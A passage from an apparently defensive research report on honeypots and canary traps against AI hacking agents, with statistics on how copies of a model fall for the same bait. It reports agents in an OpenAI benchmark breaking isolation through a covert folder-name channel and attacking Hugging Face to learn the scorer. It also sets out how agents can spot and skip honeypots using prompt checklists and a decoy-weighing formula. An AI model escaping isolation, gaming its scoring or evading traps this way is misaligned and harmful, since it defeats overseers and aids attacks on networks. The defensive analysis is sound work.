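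The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose half of all traps draw each copy 40% of the time and the other half never draw any. The average touch rate is still 20%, but the chance that a given trap raises an alert is about 50%, because a trap that works will almost certainly catch at least one of the 50 copies.

| How the copies choose | Chance of at least one alert | Chance that a second copy touches the bait if the first did | Average number of copies caught when there is an alert |
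|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.999% | 20% | 10 |
| Half of traps work 40% of the time, half never | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| All alike | 20% | 100% | 50 |

On average, 10 copies touch the bait in each of the three cases, so a defender can't use the average touch rate to tell which case applies. When copies tend to make the same choice, the trap is less likely to trigger an alert, but it catches more copies when it does.

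A little similarity between copies is enough to cause a problem. In the middle case, two copies both touch the bait 8% of the time (half of 0.4²), compared with 4% if they chose independently. Their correlation is (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25, on a scale where 1 means that they always choose alike. But the chance of an alert also depends on how touch rates vary between traps. If they varied smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, the chance would be about 85%. The middle case does worse because half of its traps never work.

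A defender can improve the odds by planting different traps. Five unrelated traps from the middle case would give a 97% chance that at least one works, while five identical traps would leave the chance at 50%. Even if all copies chose alike and each trap had a 20% chance of being touched, ten unrelated traps would give an 89% chance of an alert. The traps also have to fail for different reasons. Ten decoy keys in ten different folders are effectively one trap if the attacker's secret scanner recognises that type of key.

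If the defender records results separately for each trap, rehearsals can reveal the traps that never work. In the middle case, 20 runs against each of ten traps might produce about eight touches on each of five traps and none on the others. The pooled result, 40 touches in 200 runs, would hide this difference. A trap with a true touch rate of 40% would go untouched in only about one in 27,000 sets of 20 runs, so the defender could safely replace the five that failed.

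### New samples from the same weights

In Ghifiardi's test, one small model tried a canary key in 19 of 20 sessions, which is direct evidence that a trap can keep working on new samples. At that rate, most copies will take the bait whether or not their choices are correlated. But the test used only one trap, so it doesn't show how often other traps would fail on every copy.

A copy may also change its choice during a single attack. In a quarter of the main runs by Pasquini and colleagues, the agent gave both its true model name and a false one. A trap that lets an agent try again may therefore catch a copy that avoided it the first time.

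Outside security, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much a model repeats itself when a request has many good answers. They had 25 models answer 100 requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as one for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They then compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 would be identical. A sampling method designed to increase variety reduced the repetition, but 61% of pairs were still above 0.8.

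These results support the idea that copies of a model have similar tendencies, but we can't calculate a touch rate from them. Answers to the same request will resemble each other somewhat, whoever writes them.

### Another prompt or harness

Across different tasks, prompt wordings and harnesses, agents gave the Shibboleth traps their true model name at some point in 84% to 91% of runs, depending on the trap. The rate of false names varied much more between traps. Agents gave at least one false name in 38% of runs on the MCP trap, 19% on the A2A trap and 54% on the SSH trap.

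A defender who measured false names only on the A2A trap would have badly underestimated how common they were on the SSH trap. The same could happen with touch rates, so a rate from one trap is a weak guide to the rate on another, even for the same models.

The high rates of true names are also averages over many prompts, so some prompts could produce far fewer. An explicit instruction to lie, for example, almost eliminated true names. Ordinary rewording may have less effect. Jiang and colleagues found that paraphrased requests still produced some of the same phrases, word for word.

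### New versions and fine-tuned models

Related models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because accurate models often agree just by being right.

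Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One of them could also process images and was apparently based on a text-only model related to the other. Most relationships between models had much weaker effects. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer by 6.6 points. On Helm, a shared developer raised it by 2.2 points.

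A close relative of a tested model might share almost all of its mistakes, but a defender can't assume this just because the same company made both. Even releases in the same series can treat bait very differently, as two Kimi models did in Horizon3's questionnaire.

The effect of fine-tuning is harder to judge from these results because the questionnaire compared released products. A direct test would be to run a model against a set of traps, fine-tune it, and run it against the same traps again. The result would probably depend on which behaviors the fine-tuning changed.

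### Different models

Models from different developers also share mistakes. On Helm, the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both missed. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. One extreme pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

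However, two models may agree more often than random choice would predict because a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, even if they have nothing else in common. That would make their agreement weaker evidence of shared training, but it would help a defender, whose bait is meant to tempt any attacker into a wrong choice.

More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. The researchers' statistical model for Helm predicts about 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy, and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. An attacker who switches between several leading models might therefore gain less variety than expected.

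Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation that resembles the example of the 50 copies. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if 20 firms had ranked them independently. If getting an interview is like being touched by an attacker, those applicants are like traps that no model touches.

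The comparison is loose because the résumés differed in how well they suited the job and some firms would have used the same model by chance. But bait also differs in quality, so a defender who tested only one model could easily choose a trap that many other models would ignore.

Different models also write similarly. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 71% to 82% between models' answers to the same request. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

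Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much this shows. Jiang and colleagues had compared the answers with answers to unrelated requests, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the measured similarity to the shared topic, since any two metaphors about time will have something in common. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the unrelated answers a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

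In the study's best-known example, the models' metaphors for time seemed to form two main groups, rivers and weavers. The critics also reject this finding, because several other ways of grouping the answers contradicted it. Some of the effect survived Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. They also found that prompting reliably made answers more varied, so an operator may be able to make copies less alike without changing the weights.

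### From similar answers to similar attack decisions

Embedding similarity is a poor measure of whether two agents will fall for the same trap, because similar answers don't necessarily lead to similar attacks. "Try the key in this file" and "don't try the key in this file" would probably have very similar embeddings, but only the first leads to an alert. Two models can also describe their plans quite differently and then run the same command.

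Shared errors on multiple-choice questions are more relevant, since an agent looking through a list of files also has to choose between options. But an attack may involve hundreds of choices rather than one. Different commands add different output to the context, so a small early difference could send two copies to different parts of a network, and one might never see the bait.

The target can also make agents behave alike, as when the attackers in *Synthetic APTs* kept taking over the same management tool. Such convergence is little evidence about the effect of shared weights, but it suggests placing bait on routes that the target makes attractive to every attacker.

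In simulated attacks, most models responded to the Shibboleth traps with retired model names, which is direct evidence of a shared mistake. But the agents were only choosing a name to write in a field, and they might agree less often about whether to use a suspicious password.

When models take most of the bait, some of what catches one must also catch another, even if the models have nothing in common. The models in Horizon3's questionnaire took an average of 78.5% of the bait. If two models each took exactly that share, at least 57% of the bait (2 × 78.5% − 100%) would catch both, so bait that caught one would catch the other at least 73% of the time.

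That guarantee does not hold at the lower rates seen with live agents. In AgentLSD, Gemma took bait in 39% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 57%. Those rates add up to less than 100%, so the two models could take bait in entirely different challenges. To measure the overlap, a defender would have to run both models against the same traps and record which traps each one touched.

### Copies that warn each other

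Copies of a model with fixed weights can still learn from each other when one writes a message that another reads into its context. An attacker could set up a channel for these messages, but agents have also created one without permission.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some noticed that they could create folders in a shared store of software packages and used the folder names as messages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored their work. METR estimates that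 about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. METR suggests this may be because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. If so, copies may need to write very little to pass on what they have learned.

The agents also warned each other about dangers. One agent volunteered to try to force its own computing environment to reset, then stopped responding. Over the next ten minutes, others concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the experiment. Another agent reported that a stolen Hugging Face access token no longer worked. METR's account shows that copies can share the kind of information a honeypot warning would contain, but it includes no such warnings, and none of these dangers was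 a defender's decoy.

An agent can warn others only about what it notices. When some agents lost access to systems they had been using, one guessed that the service was under maintenance or overloaded, and decided to wait. A canary key that fails like an ordinary expired key might also leave agents with little to tell each other. An agent is more likely to notice the trap if it is cut off as soon as it touches the bait, so the defender may have to choose between stopping one copy quickly and keeping the trap secret from the rest.

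Warnings between copies would also reduce the number of alerts. Suppose the 50 copies reach the bait one after another, each with an independent 20% chance of touching it, and the first to touch it warns the others in time for them to avoid it. The defender still has a 99.999% chance of an alert, but gets only one instead of an average of ten. Waiting for a second alert before searching for other copies would therefore be risky.

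A group might sacrifice a copy to test suspected bait. In the OpenAI incident, agents recruited other agents that had little budget left to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. One agent that still had a large budget agreed to end its run early for the group after others pressured it.

Shared messages can also spread mistakes. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they warned newcomers not to look at them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had looked. METR believes OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers. A false warning like this might help a defender, much as Tracebit's fake security report made some agents avoid real targets.

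Planting a false warning in the group's own channel could be difficult, though. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys for this by the end of 13 July. But METR found an agent that apparently trusted a signature without checking it.

The incident also shows that many copies can make the same risky decision. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR describes only one that refused to take part at all. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer. These similarities are weak evidence that the weights alone made the agents choose alike, because they had read many of the same messages and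 many had impossible tasks. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the messages, researchers would have to give isolated copies the same opportunity.

One small episode suggests that copies can have the same idea without one telling the other. An agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another did the same. METR believes the second agent came up with the idea independently. But METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and says errors probably remain, so details like this are less certain than the scale of the communication.

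Varied traps also limit how much a warning can help the attacker. If one copy tells the others to avoid a particular password file, they may still connect to a decoy server or try a planted key in a cloud configuration. A broader warning to distrust every credential would protect them from more traps, but they would also have to give up the real credentials they found.

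## How an attacker can adapt without retraining the model

An operator can add a warning about a trap to every copy's instructions before the attack starts, so the copies don't have to warn each other. The weights stay frozen, but the operator controls almost everything else that affects what the agent does. How much a warning weakens a trap depends on whether the attacker knows what to look for and how many real targets the agent skips out of caution.

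### What an attacker can change

The easiest change is to give the agent new instructions. An operator can tell it to distrust anything that is easy to find, or to hide its model's name, and every copy started afterwards receives the new instructions.

An attacker can store notes from one attack to use in the next, but the lessons in them can be wrong. In tests by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX's tools often returned records from earlier tasks, and the researchers couldn't establish whether these helped or misled the attacker. Their defence still reduced compromises significantly when they left out the tasks for which ARTEX had records of the same vulnerability.

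A filter in the harness can detect bait without relying on the model's judgement. TruffleHog, for example, recognises some canary keys. But a filter may look stronger in tests than it is. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence against planted instructions, warns that a fixed set of test texts can substantially overstate protection. Its own tests give a simulated opponent a description of the defence and 200 tries per case. A defender with a copy of the attacker's harness could test bait against its filters in the same way.

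An operator can also switch models, though the replacement may be easier to catch, as Kimi K2.5 was after K2 Thinking in Horizon3's questionnaire.

Finally, a person can review what the agent finds and may recognise bait that it missed. Reviewing 1,000 credentials at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, and some of the fastest attacks have gone ahead without human review. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who combined a coding chatbot with a prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbook files. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without an operator.

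*PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection, points out that researchers call an attacker "adaptive" either for knowing how the defence works or for improving an attack through repeated tries. Repeated tries against a honeypot are risky because each one may raise an alert. An attacker who knows which honeypot software the defender uses can avoid that risk by practising on a private copy, much as the defender rehearses with the attacker's model.

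### Adding known honeypot signs to the prompt

The best evidence that a prompt can make a difference comes from *Rouxii*, which tested three open models, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1, in the same harness against eleven network setups. The setups combined a real SSH server with three open-source honeypots: Cowrie, which imitates SSH; Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers; and GasPot, which imitates a fuel tank gauge. The experiment produced 1,544 reports over 12 rounds, including reports from runs by two other agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy.

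Fixed programs did the scanning, and the model decided which programs to run and whether each service was real. In one group of runs, the model received only the raw results. In the other, the harness attached known honeypot signs to the results, and the prompt gave a rule for classifying them. The model encountered 1,008 honeypot services in each group and correctly identified 189 (19%) in the first and 979 (97%) in the second.

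| Honeypot service | Identified without the signs, by model | Identified with the signs, by model |
|---|---|---|
| SSH server | 42% to 100% | 94% to 100% |
| Industrial controller, Modbus protocol | 0% | 69% to 100% |
| Industrial controller, S7 protocol | 0% to 6% | 99% to 100% |
| Industrial controller, web page | 0% to 81% | 99% to 100% |
| Fuel-tank gauge | 0% to 7% | 97% to 100% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The first group never exceeded 23.8% in the 12 rounds, and the second never fell below 94%.

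The extra suspicion didn't lead to more false alarms. Agents with the signs called the real SSH server a honeypot in 1 of 142 verdicts (0.7%), compared with 7 of 142 (4.9%) without them. The 95% interval for the lower rate extends to about 4%. The comparison covers only one kind of real service, because the researchers had no real industrial equipment to test. An agent that recognised every fake controller might also have rejected many real ones.

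Both groups saw nearly the same evidence. The harness logged at least one relevant sign for 1,232 of 1,237 verdicts in the first group and 1,247 of 1,252 in the second. The researchers conclude that the models usually had the evidence they needed but did not recognize it as deception until the prompt explained it.

The experiment shows that a frozen model can apply a good checklist, which is all an attacker needs against a honeypot that the checklist covers. The verdicts include services that weren't honeypots, so the models couldn't have told real services from fake ones just by whether a sign was logged. But the instructed models also received a classification rule, and the harness had already picked out the signs for them, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the prompt made them better at noticing deception in general.

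### Traps that the prompt doesn't describe

The signs listed in the prompt were for the same three honeypots that the agents were then tested on. All three are public projects, and researchers had already published ways to recognise them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an instructed agent would recognise a honeypot nobody has written about.

Roh and colleagues came closer to testing this. In every run, including those without a defence, they told the attacker to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them against the application. Their decoys were new and specific to each application. ARTEX still fell for many of them. Its output contained a planted secret in 55 of the 110 valid runs with decoys. ARTEX questioned the secret in only seven of those 55 runs, reported it as genuine in 30, and never recorded it as a finding in the other 18.

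ARTEX formed its doubts by checking for inconsistencies. In one run it decided that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, but then reported a planted key from the same file as genuine. General advice to be sceptical seems to make an agent test individual items, but it may not make the agent distrust everything found with them.

The two experiments used different models, targets and instructions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much specific knowledge helps. Roh and colleagues gave their attackers no procedure for detecting deception and say that attackers who expect deception remain untested. A checklist may not work on unfamiliar decoys, since AgentSnare still protected every application in its small test against Rouxii. A better test would give the same agent a general procedure for spotting traps, then compare its results on published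 and unpublished traps.

Even a warning that names the trap may not stop an agent from using it. *AgentShield* (2026) places fake tools among those available to a company's own AI agents, so that a hijacked agent reveals itself by using one. Agents still called the fake tools 87 times in tests where the attack text identified a particular tool as a trap. But that warning was part of the attacker's planted text, which models should give less weight than their operator's instructions, so a warning from the operator might work better.

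### Deciding which hosts to skip

An agent can avoid a suspected decoy without being certain that it is one. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, built an agent that weighs the chance that a host is a decoy against its value as a target. They gave it 20 hosts (8 honeypots and 12 real machines with known weaknesses) and $1 to $5 to spend on model fees.

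The agent ran on o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, but its suspicion came from separate software in the harness. This software gives each host a score b, from 0 to 1, for how genuine it looks, and rejects any host below 0.5. The agent then attacks the remaining host with the highest value of:

s = bV − (1 − b)P − μc

V is the severity of the host's known weakness, also from 0 to 1. P is a penalty for entering a honeypot. The researchers set it at 0.438, based on the money that a simpler policy wasted inside one. The last term lowers the priority of a host if the agent has already spent an amount c on it, and μ rises when the agent spends faster than planned.

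Suppose the agent hasn't yet spent anything on either of two hosts. One has a severe weakness (V = 0.98) but looks doubtful (b = 0.55), so its score is 0.539 − 0.197, or about 0.34. The other has a milder weakness (V = 0.6) but looks more genuine (b = 0.8), so it scores 0.48 − 0.088, or about 0.39, and the agent attacks it first.

With $5 to spend, the agent broke into 11 real hosts across three runs. It broke into nine when it divided the money equally between hosts, and seven when it chose hosts at random. With $1, it broke into only one under each policy, because the money ran out before the choice of target could matter much. The agent could break into at most four of the real hosts per run, so 11 was close to the maximum of 12. Three runs per budget are too few to show how large the advantage is.

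Much of the agent's advantage came from taking into account the money it had already spent, and little came from screening out honeypots beforehand. Without the initial screening, it still broke into ten real hosts, although it wasted $0.61 per run on honeypots instead of $0.18. Without the term for money already spent, it broke into only one real host.

A second check, run after the agent had broken in, separated all eight honeypot cases from the eight real ones. But the researchers had configured the honeypots and the real machines to differ in the behaviour that this check measured. A defender's network may not have that difference, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the check would work elsewhere.

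These results are less worrying for a defender who uses honeypots as alarms. At the $5 budget, the agent entered honeypots at a rate of 58%, the same as when it chose at random. The screening software also has to contact a host before scoring it, and that contact may raise an alert. An agent that leaves a decoy early can save money, but it may already have raised an alert.

### What suspicion costs an attacker

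An agent that avoids every doubtful host will also avoid some real ones. The screening by Xie and colleagues caught four of the eight honeypots and rejected none of the 12 real hosts. A cruder check, which used only the banner each service sent, caught three honeypots and rejected one real host. Because the test included only 12 real hosts, even the better check's true rate of wrongly rejecting them could be as high as 24%.

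How cautious an attacker should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If b were a true probability, the formula would favour attacking an untouched host whenever b is above P / (P + V). For a weakness with V = 0.9 and the researchers' penalty of 0.438, that threshold is about 33%, so the agent would attack some hosts that were probably fake. But their penalty covers only wasted money. An attacker who could lose access to the whole network might set P at 5, which would raise the threshold to about 85%. The agent would then skip a host with an 80% chance of being real.

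Avoiding suspected honeypots is easier when an attacker has many possible targets. An attacker searching 25,000 servers for any way in can skip every doubtful one and still have plenty left, but one who wants a particular company's customer database may have no alternative to the server that looks suspicious.

Suspicion can also slow an attacker who never identifies a decoy. The *Rouxii* paper cites the Tularosa study, which tested 130 professional red-teamers. Those who had heard that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably tell which systems were fake. AI agents may react similarly, since Tracebit's agents succeeded less often after being warned about deception.

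*Rouxii* asked each model for its next step, then asked again after mentioning that honeypots were present. When a model had first planned an attack, it switched to avoiding the target in 40% of cases with the list of signs and 23% without it. These figures combine real services and honeypots, so they don't show how many real targets the models avoided because of the warning.

An agent with poor information may mistake real systems for honeypots and also fail to recognize actual honeypots. PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, which had no list of honeypot signs, each called the real SSH server a honeypot in about 19% of their verdicts and missed most of the actual honeypots.

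### Real systems that look like decoys

If attackers avoid anything that resembles a honeypot, a defender could make real systems resemble honeypots. The idea predates AI agents. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) describes an earlier proposal for "fake honeypots", real systems disguised as decoys to scare attackers away. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) mentions the same proposal as a way to exploit an attacker's uncertainty.

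In a network of 80 real systems and 20 decoys, an agent that recognised decoys as well as the instructed agents in *Rouxii* did would flag about 19 decoys and probably no more than one real system. It could skip everything it flagged and lose almost no real targets. If the defender gave half the real systems the same signs as the decoys, and the agent flagged those systems just as often, it would flag about 58 systems, 39 of them real. The agent could skip them all and lose nearly half its real targets, or attack them and risk touching the decoys.

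In the closest test with AI agents, Tracebit used a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries, which kept some models away from those targets. A written claim is easier to plant than convincing technical signs, but attackers may also learn to ignore it more easily.

Disguising a real system as a honeypot does nothing against an agent that never checks for honeypots, or an attacker who targets them deliberately. A careful attacker could also check for other signs of a honeypot that the defender hadn't copied. The disguise must also leave the real system secure. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* makes this point about fake vulnerabilities, which must not be exploitable when a defender puts them on a working machine.

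### How publication wears out a trap

Once someone publishes a way to recognise a trap, an attacker can add it to an agent's prompt the same day. The signs in the *Rouxii* prompt came from published research of this kind. An agent with a search tool might also look up a suspected trap during an attack. Roh and colleagues switched off ARTEX's web tools, so their results don't show how well the decoys would work against an agent that can search the web.

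Publishing details of a trap can also affect later models through their training data. This takes longer because a developer has to train and release a new model, but an attacker using that model then benefits without knowing about the trap. The *Rouxii* results without hints are consistent with this effect. The models often recognised the SSH honeypot, Cowrie, but rarely the industrial ones, which the researchers attribute to the larger amount of training text about common protocols. They didn't test whether the models had learned about Cowrie itself or only knew how a normal SSH server behaves.

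Attackers can use a published sign of a honeypot for years if defenders don't update their honeypots. The *Rouxii* paper cites an internet-wide study that identified 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had not been updated for at least 31 months. The software's maintainers can remove a sign quickly, but the change protects only the defenders who install it.

A defender who publishes the method can limit the damage by keeping the individual traps private. *PIPETTE* assumes that an attacker knows how the defence works, which is a sensible assumption for traps too. Someone who had read about the Gingerbread House would know that it uses fake pages and credentials, but not which pages it had added to a particular application. The system also replaces its fake values on every run, so a list of old ones wouldn't help.

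Researchers have a harder choice about whether to publish the details, since others can't check their results without them. Roh and colleagues intend to release the decoy plans for their test applications. That would let others repeat the experiment, but later models may be trained on the plans. A model's success against those decoys would then be poor evidence of how it handles new ones.

### Prompt changes and redesigns

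Changing a prompt takes minutes and can affect every new copy of the agent at once. A defender can also work quickly. The Gingerbread House needed a median of 7 to 16 minutes and about $2 to plan decoys for one application. But an attack may last less than half an hour, so a new plan would mostly help against the next one. At the same rate, planning for 100 applications one after another would take roughly 12 to 27 hours and cost $200 to $240. The defender would then have to install the decoys and rehearse against them.

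Editing a prompt is faster than redesigning a trap only once the attacker knows what to write. The attacker may not realise that a failed key was bait, or know how it differed from a real one. The defender usually has a record of what the agent touched and can redesign the trap without waiting for a publication or a warning. A little-known trap can therefore stay ahead of an attacker who edits prompts quickly, though a widely known trap may already be out of date.

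A redesign helps the defender more if it changes what the attacker has to be cautious about. When Ghifiardi moved the canary from a backup file to the debugging page, an instruction to avoid backup files would have become useless. An instruction to distrust any key on a debugging page would have worked, but it would also have made the agent ignore the real key that the page used to leak.
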